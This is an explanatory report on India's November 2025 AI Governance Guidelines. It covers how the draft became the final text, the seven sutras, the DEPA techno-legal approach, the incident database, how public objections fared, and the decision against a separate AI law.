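# India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025: from the Principal Scientific Adviser's draft to the final text

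## Who wrote the draft and the final Guidelines?

The India AI Governance Guidelines are the Indian government's framework for artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued them on 5 November 2025, after two years of committee work. They contain seven principles, recommendations to government, a timetable, and advice for companies and regulators, but have no legal force of their own.

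In January 2025 MeitY published a draft, the "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development", and asked for public comment. A subcommittee had written it under an Advisory Group chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser. After the consultation MeitY appointed a new drafting committee, which wrote the Guidelines. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the engineering university IIT Madras, chaired both the subcommittee and the drafting committee.

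### The PSA, MeitY and the IndiaAI Mission

The Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) advises the prime minister and cabinet on science and technology, supported by the Office of the PSA. Ajay Kumar Sood held the post when the Guidelines came out. The office had a coordinating role on AI. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India, reports that the government had asked the office to consult the ministries and give "strategic guidance" on regulation.

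MeitY is the "nodal", or lead, ministry for technology regulation. S. Krishnan was its Secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, and its junior minister, Jitin Prasada, answered many of Parliament's questions on AI. Mohanty and Sahu found that MeitY preferred a "light touch approach", but one official who worked on AI policy told them that the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks. This disagreement within the government helps explain why it wanted a cross-ministry group.

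The IndiaAI Mission is the government's spending programme for AI. The cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024, and Mohanty and Sahu put its initial budget at 10,300 crore rupees (about $1.3 billion) over five years. MeitY's *Dedicated Regulatory Authority for AI* (2024), a written answer to Parliament by Prasada, describes the Mission's seven "pillars": computing power, skills, startup finance, an innovation centre for Indian models, a datasets platform, applications, and "Safe & Trusted AI". The last funds work on matters such as bias and privacy. The Mission and the ministry share senior staff. Abhishek Singh, the Mission's chief executive, was also an Additional Secretary at MeitY. MeitY issued the Guidelines under the Mission's name.

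### The draft

The government set up the PSA's Advisory Group in 2023 to develop what it called an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". The month is uncertain: Ravindran's slides give September, while the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum (USISPF, 2025) gives 9 November. The Forum probably confused the group with the subcommittee, which MeitY constituted on 9 November 2023 according to both the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, and *Advisory Activities* by CeRAI, Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras.

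In April 2024, Mishra reported in the *Business Standard* article *Artificial intelligence framework on the anvil, brainstorming begins* that the PSA's group included ministries, academics, the software industry association Nasscom and iSPIRT, a think tank for software product companies. The newspaper expected dedicated regulation after that year's general election. The subcommittee had the more modest task of looking for gaps in existing arrangements and recommending a governance framework. It had a draft by October 2024, when the *Hindustan Times* described the contents. MeitY published the draft on 6 January 2025, though USISPF and the *Hindustan Times* date the release to 7 January.

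The subcommittee made six recommendations. The news site Storyboard18 printed them in something close to the original wording, and two lawyers, Rishikaa and Singh (2025), in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, summarised them for their firm's clients. In brief:

1. The government should set up a permanent inter-ministerial committee or governance group, with officials and outside experts, to coordinate the many bodies that deal with AI.
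2. MeitY should house a technical secretariat to advise that committee and act as its point of coordination.
3. The secretariat should run a database of AI incidents, so that policy can respond to harms that have actually occurred in India.
4. The secretariat should persuade companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency, with baseline commitments for highly capable or widely used systems.
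5. The secretariat should study whether technical measures, such as watermarks on AI-generated media, can reduce the risks.
6. A sub-group should work with MeitY on measures for the proposed Digital India Act, the planned successor to the Information Technology Act of 2000.

MeitY, or a secretariat inside it, would have done most of this work. Little would have been compulsory. According to the *Hindustan Times* report, reposted by SFIT Library (2025), only public-sector organisations would at first have had to report incidents, while private firms would have been encouraged to. The subcommittee wanted the reporting rules to protect confidentiality and to focus on "harm mitigation, not fault finding". Rishikaa and Singh complained that the subcommittee had given no timetable and had not explained how the committee and the secretariat would work together.

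### Whether it was "the PSA's draft"

The draft is often called the PSA's, which is partly right because the subcommittee sat under the PSA's group. IndiaAI, the Mission's website, describes the subcommittee as working "under the Advisory Group's guidance". The drafting committee wrote in Annexure 1 of MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* that the PSA's committee had itself set up the subcommittee.

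The sources closer to 2023 credit MeitY with constituting the subcommittee. CeRAI lists the subcommittee among Ravindran's work for the Office of the PSA, but adds that MeitY constituted it. Mohanty and Sahu give the most exact description, writing that MeitY convened the subcommittee and that it reported to the PSA. This fits nearly all the evidence. The ministry made the appointments and later published the result, and the PSA's group oversaw the work in between. "The PSA's draft" is therefore a fair description of who supervised the text. But MeitY was involved in that text from the start, so the phrase should not be taken to mean that the PSA's office wrote one policy and MeitY then replaced it with another.

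### The consultation

MeitY first gave the public three weeks to respond, until 27 January 2025. Stakeholders asked for more time, and the ministry extended the deadline to 27 February (Nagar, 2025, *MeitY extends deadline for public comments*).

Two official counts of the responses, both given after the deadline, differ widely. *Public consultation on 'AI Governance Guidelines Development' completed, over 100 suggestions received* (Nagar, 2025) reports that Prasada told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, on 19 March that the ministry had received "more than 100 suggestions". In Annexure 1 of the final text, the drafting committee put the figure at more than 2,500 submissions, from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. The ministry may have counted responding organisations in March and separate comments later, but it has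 not explained the gap. It is safer to read the larger figure as a count of comments than as a count of separate respondents.

### The drafting committee of July 2025

MeitY constituted the drafting committee in July 2025. At the launch, Singh called it "a second committee" and said its job was to review the public's comments and refine the guidelines (Press Information Bureau, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission*, 2025). The committee's executive summary describes a wider mandate to draw on the literature, review existing laws, study developments abroad and develop suitable guidelines for India. That is closer to an instruction to write a new text than to edit an old one.

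It had eleven members. In Annexure 1 the committee names only three people from the earlier subcommittee, and all three appear again:

| Member | Post in 2025 | Named as a subcommittee member |
|---|---|---|
| Balaraman Ravindran (chair) | Professor, IIT Madras | Yes |
| Debjani Ghosh | Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog | Yes |
| Sharad Sharma | Co-founder, iSPIRT | Yes |
| Abhishek Singh | Additional Secretary, MeitY; chief executive, IndiaAI Mission | No |
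| Kavita Bhatia | Scientist, MeitY; chief operating officer, IndiaAI Mission | No |
| Abhishek Aggarwal | Scientist, MeitY | No |
| Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan | Deputy general manager, IndiaAI | No |
| Avinash Agarwal | Deputy director general, Department of Telecommunications | No |
| Kalika Bali | Adviser on Safe and Trusted AI, IndiaAI; Microsoft Research India | No |
| Rahul Matthan | Partner, Trilegal (a law firm) | No |
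| Amlan Mohanty | Non-Resident Fellow, NITI Aayog | No |

NITI Aayog is the government's policy think tank. The table lists two employers for Bali because the sources differ. The Press Information Bureau listed her as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft, while the committee listed her only as an adviser to IndiaAI. The difference matters a little because, by the Bureau's account, an employee of a large AI company helped write the national framework, and someone who read only Annexure 1 would not know it.

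Four of the eleven worked for MeitY or the IndiaAI Mission, or five with Bali. Nobody on the list gave the Office of the PSA as an employer, and nobody came from a consumer or civil-liberties group. Sood's part in the final text was more ceremonial. He wrote the preface and unveiled the Guidelines on 5 November, with Krishnan, Singh, Bhatia and Ravindran present. (Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation on report* (2025), an entry in a database of digital regulation, puts the release a day earlier, against the government's own announcement.)

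Several members had already published on the questions before the committee, which cited their work. The reference list includes an essay by Matthan, a paper by Mohanty on self-regulation, and separate proposals for AI incident reporting that Ravindran and Agarwal had each written with a co-author. It also includes an iSPIRT explainer on "techno-legal" regulation, which means building legal requirements into the design of a technical system. Ravindran had sat on the Reserve Bank of India committee whose seven principles the Guidelines adapt. In their 2024 Carnegie India study, Mohanty and Sahu had urged the government to update the law's categories of online platform to fit AI companies, and the Guidelines contain the same recommendation. Such overlap is common in expert committees and does not prove that any one member was responsible for a recommendation, but it suggests that the public's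 comments were only one source of the new text.

### The shared terms of reference

In Annexure 1 the committee gives a single set of terms of reference for the subcommittee and the drafting committee. Both bodies were to:

- recommend a framework that promotes innovation and the adoption of AI in India while reducing the risks to individuals and society;
- give a rationale for India's approach that rests on local factors;
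- create a foundation of trust for the long-term growth, resilience and sustainability of the country's digital ecosystem;
- provide practical guidelines for industry, to make business easier and Indian firms more competitive abroad;
- provide principles to help sectoral agencies and regulators make decisions about AI.

Only the first item mentions risk, in the same sentence as innovation. The list has no direct question about whether India needs an AI statute, although the parent group's title contained the words "regulatory framework". This wording, however, comes from a document of November 2025. Older descriptions of the subcommittee's task, from CeRAI and the Centre for Internet & Society, mention gaps and a comprehensive framework but not competitiveness or ease of business. The emphasis on growth may date from 2023, or the committee may have restated an older brief in the language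 of 2025.

### Layout and legal status

The Guidelines have four parts. Part 1 sets out the seven principles, or *sutras*. Part 2, by far the longest, contains the recommendations under six headings: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. Part 3 has an action plan, which sorts the work into short, medium and long term without calendar dates, and a table that assigns functions to existing and proposed bodies. Part 4 has only two pages of guidance for companies and regulators. Under Part 4, companies should, among other things, obey existing law, adopt voluntary standards, publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain about harm from AI. Regulators should give priority to real and present harms and avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary. A glossary and six annexures follow.

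None of this creates a legal duty. In a statement to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, on 19 December 2025, Prasada said that the Guidelines are "principle-based and not prescriptive" and introduce no new statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). They rely on existing laws, such as the Information Technology Act and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and on sector-specific rules.

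The title of that release overstates what the Guidelines can do. They are not binding, so they cannot stop a company from deploying a high-risk system. A sectoral regulator, such as the Reserve Bank for banking, can do so only if a statute already gives it the power, because the Guidelines grant none. The committee wrote that some baseline voluntary measures may become mandatory as the industry matures, with sectoral regulators to enforce them, but it did not say which measures or when.

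## What changed between the draft and the final text?

The drafting committee replaced the draft's principles but kept many of its recommendations. On launch day, The Hindu called the Guidelines a "significantly changed revision" of the January text, in a report reposted as LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). The report described a shift from minimising risk to "promoting innovation with guardrails" and said the committee had removed much of the groundwork by NITI Aayog and the OECD.

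This is accurate for the principles and the emphasis. In *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, a commentary for the website Tech Policy Press, Sridhar (2025) found that the draft made minimising harm the "core focus" of regulation. By November, the committee's "primary goal at this stage" was to use AI for growth, inclusive development, resilience and competitiveness.

The Hindu's description fits the recommendations less well. Both texts propose a cross-ministry coordinating group, an incident database, voluntary commitments by companies and technical measures to help enforce the law. Ravindran told reporters that the committee had chosen the name "AI Governance Guidelines, not AI regulation" so that nobody would think it "throttles AI adoption", but the draft already had "AI Governance Guidelines" in its title. Sridhar had also criticised the draft for relying on self-regulation.

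### Eight principles and seven sutras

The table sets the draft's principles, as Rishikaa and Singh summarised them, beside the closest sutras.

| Draft principle (January 2025) | What it called for | Closest sutra (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough information for users to understand the AI system they are dealing with | Understandable by Design |
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for their systems and the results | Accountability |
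| Safety, reliability and robustness | Resilience to errors and misuse, with regular monitoring | Safety, Resilience and Sustainability |
| Privacy and security | Compliance with data protection law and respect for users' privacy | None |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Inclusive systems that do not perpetuate prejudice | Fairness and Equity |
| Human-centred values and "do no harm" | Human oversight, respect for the rule of law, few adverse effects on society | People First |
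| Inclusive and sustainable innovation | Benefits for all, in line with the UN's development goals | Divided among several |
| Digital by design governance | Use of digital technology to regulate AI and secure compliance | None |
| None | | Trust is the Foundation |
| None | | Innovation over Restraint |

In the final text the sutras mean roughly the following:

1. *Trust is the Foundation.* People need to trust the technology, the organisations that build it and the institutions that supervise it. Otherwise few will use AI and its benefits will stay small.
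2. *People First.* Humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible", and the systems should reflect the values of the people they serve.
3. *Innovation over Restraint.* Governance should encourage adoption and, other things being equal, favour responsible innovation over caution.
4. *Fairness and Equity.* Developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
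5. *Accountability.* Developers and deployers should be visible and answerable, according to their function, the risk of harm and the care the rules require of them.
6. *Understandable by Design.* Users and regulators should get explanations of how a system works and what its deployer expects it to do, as far as this is technically feasible.
7. *Safety, Resilience and Sustainability.* Systems should detect anomalies and give early warning of harm. Developers should save resources, for example by using smaller models.

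The clearest loss is privacy, which the explanations of the seven sutras don't mention. The committee did address privacy elsewhere, in its recommendations on data protection and voluntary measures, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act applies whatever the sutras contain. But a regulator who uses the sutras as a checklist will find no principle in favour of privacy, although there is one in favour of innovation. Among the sutras, security appears only as the word "secure" in the executive summary's explanation of the last one.

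"Digital by design governance" moved from the principles to the recommendations, where it became the techno-legal approach. It fits better there because it is a method of enforcing rules rather than deciding what they should be.

At the launch, Sood, the PSA, said the guiding principle of India's approach was "Do No Harm", according to Republic World's *India AI Governance Guidelines Issued for Safe, Responsible AI Use Across Sectors*. That phrase comes from the draft's sixth principle and is not one of the sutras. Someone who heard only the speech would have expected a more cautious document than the final text.

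### When innovation comes first

The draft's principle on innovation concerned who should benefit. Under the new sutra, "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

Suppose an agriculture department can either license a crop-advice chatbot before launch or let it launch with a complaints line. If both options would produce the same errors, cost the same and treat farmers equally fairly, then under the sutra the department should let the chatbot launch with the complaints line.

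Suppose a hospital chain wants to use an AI system that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It would help rural clinics that have no radiologist, but it misses more cases in women than in men, and closing the gap would take another year. Other things are not equal here, because launching and waiting harm different people. The Fairness and Equity sutra supports waiting, but the clinics' patients have a strong claim to help now. The committee called trust the foundational principle but gave no method for weighing the sutras against each other, so this case remains unresolved.

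Most real disputes are like the second one, because people usually propose restraint when they expect it to prevent some harm. Read literally, then, the sutra is a tie-breaker that will seldom apply. In a February 2026 backgrounder, the government's Press Information Bureau made it sound stronger by stating that the Guidelines prioritise innovation over restraint, without mentioning the condition.

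### The Reserve Bank's version

The sutras, including the sentence with the condition, come from the Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025). FREE-AI stands for "Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence". The central bank announced the committee in December 2024 and published its report on 13 August 2025, shortly after MeitY appointed its own drafters. Four of the FREE-AI committee's eight members, Ravindran, Ghosh, Singh and Matthan, also sat on MeitY's committee. In a newspaper column, *Free-AI*, Matthan (2025) wrote that the Reserve Bank's framework, unlike most, was not "focused solely on risk".

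MeitY's committee kept all seven titles and copied the arrangement of seven sutras followed by six "pillars" of recommendations, though it changed some of the pillars. It rewrote most of the explanations for use outside finance:

- Under Trust, the Reserve Bank of India committee had argued that a sector which looks after people's money cannot compromise on trust. MeitY's committee argued from adoption instead.
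- Under People First, the bank's committee wanted final authority to rest with humans, who could override AI. It also wanted firms to tell citizens when they were dealing with AI. In the general version control became "as far as possible", and the duty to tell people disappeared from the sutra.
- Under Innovation over Restraint, MeitY's committee added national goals such as global competitiveness. It dropped a requirement that innovation fit society's values.
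- Under Fairness and Equity, "financial inclusion" became inclusive development.
- Under Accountability, the bank's committee held the firm that deploys AI fully responsible, however automated the decision. MeitY's committee added developers but made responsibility depend on function, risk and diligence.
- Under Understandable by Design, the bank's committee wanted the deploying firm to understand the outcomes. MeitY's committee extended this to users and regulators, but only where technically feasible.
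- Under the last sutra, the explicit reference to cyber risks went.

Some of these changes follow from the wider scope. A bank has a licence, a supervisor and a contract with its customer, so it is easy to tell who is responsible for a bad decision. A company that builds an app on another company's model may have none of these. But the wider scope does not explain the softer wording on human control. Nor does it explain the missing disclosure duty, since a patient has as much reason as a borrower to want to know that a machine is involved.

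The change of source also explains The Hindu's remark about earlier groundwork. The draft's principles drew on the OECD's, as submissions on the draft confirm. The final text draws on the OECD mainly for a definition of an AI incident.

### The techno-legal approach and DEPA

MeitY's committee chose DEPA, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, as its main example of the techno-legal approach, in which a system's design enforces the law. DEPA began in finance, where a loan applicant can let a bank send a statement to the lender. The applicant gives permission through a consent token, a digital record that authorises that particular transfer. The law requires consent, and the system checks for it before sharing the data. The applicant can later revoke access.

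Training an AI model is harder to fit into this scheme, since it may use thousands of people's records at once. Revocation is also a problem. As iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* concedes, nobody can reliably remove one record's influence from a trained model without retraining it. "DEPA for AI Training" therefore relies mainly on contracts between institutions, although iSPIRT, which conceived DEPA, accepts that they must still obtain consent where the law demands it. With a hospital as the data holder, the process would run like this:

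1. The hospital describes its dataset on a data exchange, where a developer can find it.
2. The two sign an electronic contract that software can read and enforce. According to Makhana Mornings' *MeitY launches handbook for controlled AI training* (2026), the project's architecture documents of 2023 have such contracts specify the datasets, the duration, the permitted uses and the terms of revocation.
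3. Encrypted records enter a "confidential clean room". iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* describes this as an isolated computing environment that can prove its integrity cryptographically. The model trains inside, and the developer does not see the raw records.
4. The training process adds random noise to satisfy "differential privacy". In its basic form, this means that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. Each use of the data spends part of a fixed "privacy budget".
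5. The results leave the clean room on the contract's terms. A ledger records the contract, the integrity checks and the budget spent, so that auditors can examine them.

The committee acknowledged that privacy technology can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks. In differential privacy, for example, a smaller ε requires more noise. DEPA also does little once training is over. It can show that a hospital allowed the use of its records, but it cannot stop a lender from misusing the finished model. The committee wanted these trade-offs examined before adoption, and asked for bias audits, transparency rules and sector-specific regulation alongside the technology.

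MeitY launched a handbook on DEPA for AI Training on 31 October 2026. Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) describes the same combination of contractual permissions, controlled computing and privacy safeguards. Abrar's *India's DEPA Framework* (2026) reports that the draft framework puts the potential value from AI at $500 billion by 2030. The finance and healthcare pilots that might test this forecast were still being planned.

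Makhana Mornings reports that the public reference software is unfinished and not meant for production use. One post on iSPIRT's site says the infrastructure is "now in place", but another is closer to the truth in calling the handbook "explicitly a draft for discussion".

Critics of the handbook have asked whether it gives individuals enough say. iSPIRT responds by citing a Canadian stroke registry that required each patient's consent in 2004. In-hospital mortality was 6.9% among patients who consented and 21.7% among those who did not, so the registry missed many of the sickest. This is good evidence that consent rules can distort medical data, but it does not settle whether companies should train commercial models on people's records without asking them.

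The outcome matters beyond data sharing because the government has since adopted the term "techno-legal" for its wider plans. On 8 October, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month as the foundation of a techno-legal framework for AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The newspaper's *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was still delayed on 6 December.

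### The incident database

MeitY's drafting committee kept the incident database that the draft had assigned to a technical secretariat, but made it federated. A national database would query and collect data from smaller ones, which sectoral regulators or other authorised bodies could run. The banking regulator, for example, could keep its own records, and the national system would search them. All the databases would record incidents in a standard format.

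Companies, public bodies, regulators and individuals could all report incidents. The committee kept reports confidential, as in the draft, and wanted to encourage them "without the threat of penalties". It also wanted to include classified intelligence on AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation, which would be held securely. Complaints from people seeking a remedy would go through a separate channel.

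Two issues need to be settled before anyone can build the incident database. The committee's section on the database does not name an operator to replace the secretariat, and the Guidelines define an incident in two different ways. The main text uses the OECD's definition, under which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The glossary covers malfunctions, unintended outcomes and unpredictable behaviour that could "potentially" cause harm. A near miss therefore counts only under the glossary's definition. A deepfake fraud counts under the main text's definition but not clearly under the glossary's, because the system does exactly what its user wants.

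The action plan schedules the groundwork for the database in the short term and its operation in the medium term. It is unclear whether any part of the database was running by December 2026.

### How the objections fared

Several organisations had sent MeitY detailed criticism of the draft. *The Centre for Internet and Society's comments and recommendations* (Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha, 2025) concentrated on exclusion, redress and checks on industry. The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, wanted less emphasis on AI as a special category and more on innovation. The digital-rights group SFLC.in also filed recommendations. The table compares the main objections, including Sridhar's, with the final text.

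| Objection to the draft | Raised by | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not set out what counts as AI | Centre for Internet & Society | The glossary defines an AI system | Met |
| The meaning of "techno-legal" is unclear | Sridhar | Defined as building legal requirements into system design | Met |
| Regulation should also promote innovation and competitiveness | Internet Governance Project | A sutra on innovation; competitiveness among the primary goals | Met |
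| Technical tools cannot settle problems such as bias | Internet Governance Project | Limits stated; audits and sector rules wanted as well | Met |
| "Digital by design" could exclude people with poor internet access | Centre for Internet & Society | No longer a principle, but the approach still builds on digital public systems | Partly met |
| It neglects the use of personal data to train AI | Sridhar | Lists the legal questions and leaves them for later review | Partly met |
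| People need rights and means of redress | Centre for Internet & Society | Recommends complaint systems; new rights only if existing rules fail | Partly met |
| An incident database acts only after harm | Centre for Internet & Society | Adds a risk assessment framework, based on evidence of harm | Partly met |
| India should draw on existing incident databases | Internet Governance Project | Proposes a new national one | Not met |
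| The principles are too vague | Internet Governance Project | The sutras are equally general | Not met |
| Cap the share of industry experts and disclose their affiliations | Centre for Internet & Society | No cap or disclosure rule for the new expert committee | Not met |
| Voluntary commitments are too weak | Sridhar | They stay voluntary, though some may become mandatory | Not met |

Requests for clearer definitions or more support for innovation generally succeeded, while requests for binding duties or limits on industry's influence generally failed. Audits, which the Centre for Internet & Society had proposed, were included in the final text, but only as a voluntary measure. The Centre had cited its own survey, in which 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies working on healthcare AI already audited or evaluated their data privacy and security. These figures suggest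 that requiring audits would have been practicable, at least in that sector.

The objection about exclusion deserved a fuller answer. The Centre for Internet & Society pointed to a land-records programme in Andhra Pradesh that used blockchain, a shared tamper-resistant ledger, and had weakened local institutions and shut out marginalised people. The programme did not use AI, but it shows that when any system enforces rules automatically, a person whose record is wrong may find no official with the power to correct it. The committee recommended complaint channels in several languages and formats, but these would help only if the people handling complaints could overrule the system.

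Annexure 1 does not record which comments the committee accepted, so a change that matches an objection was not necessarily made because of it. For example, the Internet Governance Project asked for more weight on innovation, and the final text gives it more, but the committee took the wording from the Reserve Bank.

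## Why did the Guidelines advise against a separate AI law, and has that held?

The Guidelines advise against a separate AI law for the time being. India still had no such law in early December 2026, but by then the government had said it wanted one.

MeitY's drafting committee wrote that "at this stage" India does not need a separate law to regulate AI, "given the current assessment of risks". Its action plan calls for the government to look for gaps in existing law and suggest amendments in the short term, make the amendments in the medium term, and introduce new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities" only in the long term. Because the advice depends on the current assessment of risks, a minister who argued that the risks had grown could propose an AI law sooner without contradicting the Guidelines.

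The draft of January 2025 also relied mainly on existing law, but it included a proposal for a sub-group to work with MeitY on measures for a planned new statute, the Digital India Act. The committee left this out and recommended amending the existing Information Technology Act (the IT Act) instead. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026), the government was still preparing the Digital India Act in March 2026 and intended it to deal with AI.

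### The case for existing law

The committee wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology. An error by the same model may deny someone a loan at a bank but kill a patient at a hospital. Sectoral regulators already know these fields and can issue rules for them. Most of the harms, such as fraud and defamation, are already illegal with or without AI. The committee advised enforcing the existing laws and amending any that fall short. It also wanted to avoid "burdensome regulations" while the industry was young.

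Vaishnaw, the IT minister, argued slightly differently, saying that AI regulation needed technical solutions as well as law. "The world of AI cannot be regulated simply by passing a law," he said in October 2025, according to NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025). In Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*, he contrasted India with Europe and other regions that treat AI safety as "a legal challenge".

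India could have adopted a light AI law, less strict than Europe's. The committee's own survey of other countries includes an example from Japan, which adopted an AI law in May 2025 that relies on voluntary compliance. The committee did not explain why it preferred no AI law to a light one.

The committee also did not know how large the gaps in existing law were. It found an "urgent need" for a comprehensive review of the relevant laws, which nobody had yet carried out. It concluded that existing law can address "many" of the risks, but did not claim that it can address nearly all of them.

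### Deepfakes, personal data and foetal scans

The committee's first example of what existing law can do is impersonation by deepfake. If a fraudster uses a fake video of a company director to persuade a clerk to transfer money, the police can bring charges under section 66D of the IT Act, which punishes cheating by impersonation with a computer. They can also use the criminal code of 2023, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, which punishes forgery as well as the same kind of cheating. Neither offence depends on how the fraudster made the video, so the charges don't require an AI law.

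Prosecution doesn't remove a video from the internet, though. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, reports that on 5 August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to take down deepfakes that falsely linked a cabinet minister, Nitin Gadkari, and his family to impropriety. Most victims, unlike a cabinet minister, can't afford to sue, and the court also asked why the platforms had no effective way of handling clearly abusive material without sending victims to court.

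The second example is training a model on people's personal data without their consent, which the committee left to the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. If a clinic gave patients' records to an AI developer without their consent, the patients could in principle complain to the Data Protection Board. But the Act was not yet in force when the Guidelines came out, and Nadkarni's July column says it takes full effect on 13 May 2027. The committee was therefore relying partly on a law that would not fully apply for the first eighteen months. The committee also left open how far the Act's exemptions allow training on publicly available personal data, such as social media posts.

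The third example is a possible gap in the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, which bans tests to find out the sex of a foetus because some parents use them to abort girls. The committee wanted the Act reviewed because an AI model that reads radiology images could be misused to find out the sex, but it did not explain what the Act might miss. The problem is probably that the Act was written for clinics and the people who operate scanners, whereas anyone with a copy of the image could run the software at home.

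### The gaps the committee admitted

The hardest question concerns the word "intermediary", which the IT Act defines as anyone who "receives, stores or transmits" an electronic record for another person, or provides a service connected with that record. The definition covers telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes. Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for other people's unlawful content if they do not start the transmission, choose who receives it or modify it.

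If a user posts a false accusation against a doctor on a message board, the board's owner can usually claim protection because the user wrote the post. If a chatbot invents the same accusation in reply to a question, the company behind the chatbot has a much weaker claim because nobody else wrote the accusation. If the user pastes in the accusation and asks for a translation, it is less clear whether the company is protected, since the chatbot chose the words but the user supplied the content.

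The committee thought Section 79 would probably not protect many systems that generate or modify content, and recommended amending the IT Act to settle the point. In mid-2026 an MP, Manish Tewari, asked the government whether generative AI systems and chatbots count as intermediaries. Nadkarni reports that Prasada, the junior minister, replied that it depends on the service, what the AI system does and which provisions apply. This may be correct, but it gives a company little help in deciding whether it is liable.

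Copyright in training data was the other large gap. Section 52 of the Copyright Act allows "fair dealing" for private use, including research. The committee read this as limited to non-commercial use, so it may not cover much modern AI training. It favoured an exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of works), with protection for copyright holders. But it left the details to another committee, which the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade had set up in April 2025.

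That copyright committee has stalled. It finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months, but had not prepared it by October, according to the Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused interim relief to the news agency ANI, which is suing OpenAI, and found at this preliminary stage that fair dealing covers OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles to train its models. This reading favours developers more than the committee's does. If the final judgment confirms it, the exception that the committee wanted may be largely unnecessary, and copyright holders will have more reason than developers to ask for a new law.

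### Voluntary measures, graded liability and complaints

Instead of a new law, the committee proposed weaker measures. Companies would adopt voluntary principles, technical standards, joint commitments and audits. A transparency report and a complaints channel might be enough for a low-risk system, while systems in health or finance might need further safeguards. To encourage companies to take part, the committee suggested offering them access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal immunity), government certificates and technical help. It also wanted venture capital to go to responsible firms.

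Publicity was meant to press firms to keep their promises. Firms would publish safety test results, competitors and civil society would report those that broke their promises, and parliamentary committees could question them. If this failed, binding enforcement might follow.

The committee also wanted liability to be "graded" by function, risk and care, the three tests in the Accountability sutra. For example, if an insurer's website chatbot, built on another company's model, wrongly told a customer that a policy covered flood damage, the insurer would bear much of the responsibility because it decided to let the chatbot answer such questions. It would bear more if it had never tested the answers. The model's developer might bear some if it had hidden a known fault. The insurer's duties would be much lighter if the chatbot had only given the wrong office hours.

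The principle is sensible, but a court can't apply it yet. The committee did not decide whether the customer must prove that the company was careless or the company must prove that it took care, and customers rarely have access to test records. The committee referred to the Reserve Bank committee's call for tolerance of first-time errors in finance, but insisted that the rule of law is "paramount". The missing details would have to come from amendments or sectoral regulators.

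The Guidelines are also unclear on whether complaints channels are meant to be compulsory. The guidance for companies advises them to set up a channel, but one of the committee's recommendations is to "mandate" such channels. Companies don't have to comply unless a statute or a regulator's order requires it.

The committee added that MeitY might issue a schedule for complying with these measures "in the next 9-12 months". That period could refer to issuing the schedule or to complying with the measures, but either way it ended by 5 November 2026. It is unclear whether MeitY ever published a schedule, and by that date the minister was promising a consultation on regulation instead.

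### Is light regulation enough?

Sridhar complained that the draft relied on self-regulation, and the complaint applies equally to the final text. The companies most likely to sign a voluntary code are those that would have behaved well anyway. A careless company loses little by staying out, especially a foreign one that doesn't want an Indian certificate or a place in a sandbox. The committee listed the lack of "legal enforceability or punitive action" as an essential feature of voluntary measures.

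The committee replied that such measures can adapt quickly and will provide evidence for binding rules later. Rules made too early might also burden small Indian firms more than large foreign ones. The reply would be stronger if the committee had set a test for when to move to binding rules, such as a date or a minimum share of companies taking part.

Critics can also point to weak enforcement of the laws India already has. The committee conceded that regulators' capacity is limited and that existing laws work only with "predictable and timely enforcement". In June 2026 the consumer protection authority penalised two companies for manipulative website design, and in her July column Nadkarni called the fines "very nominal". Safety work also has little funding. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information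 Technology, lists a budget of 20.46 crore rupees over five years for the IndiaAI Mission's Safe & Trusted AI pillar, about 0.2% of the mission's total.

The committee's answer was to train officials, police and prosecutors and to publish a master circular listing the laws that apply to AI. It could also fairly argue that a new law would depend on the same police and courts, so weak enforcement is a reason for a new law only if that law also creates a regulator with staff and the power to impose serious fines.

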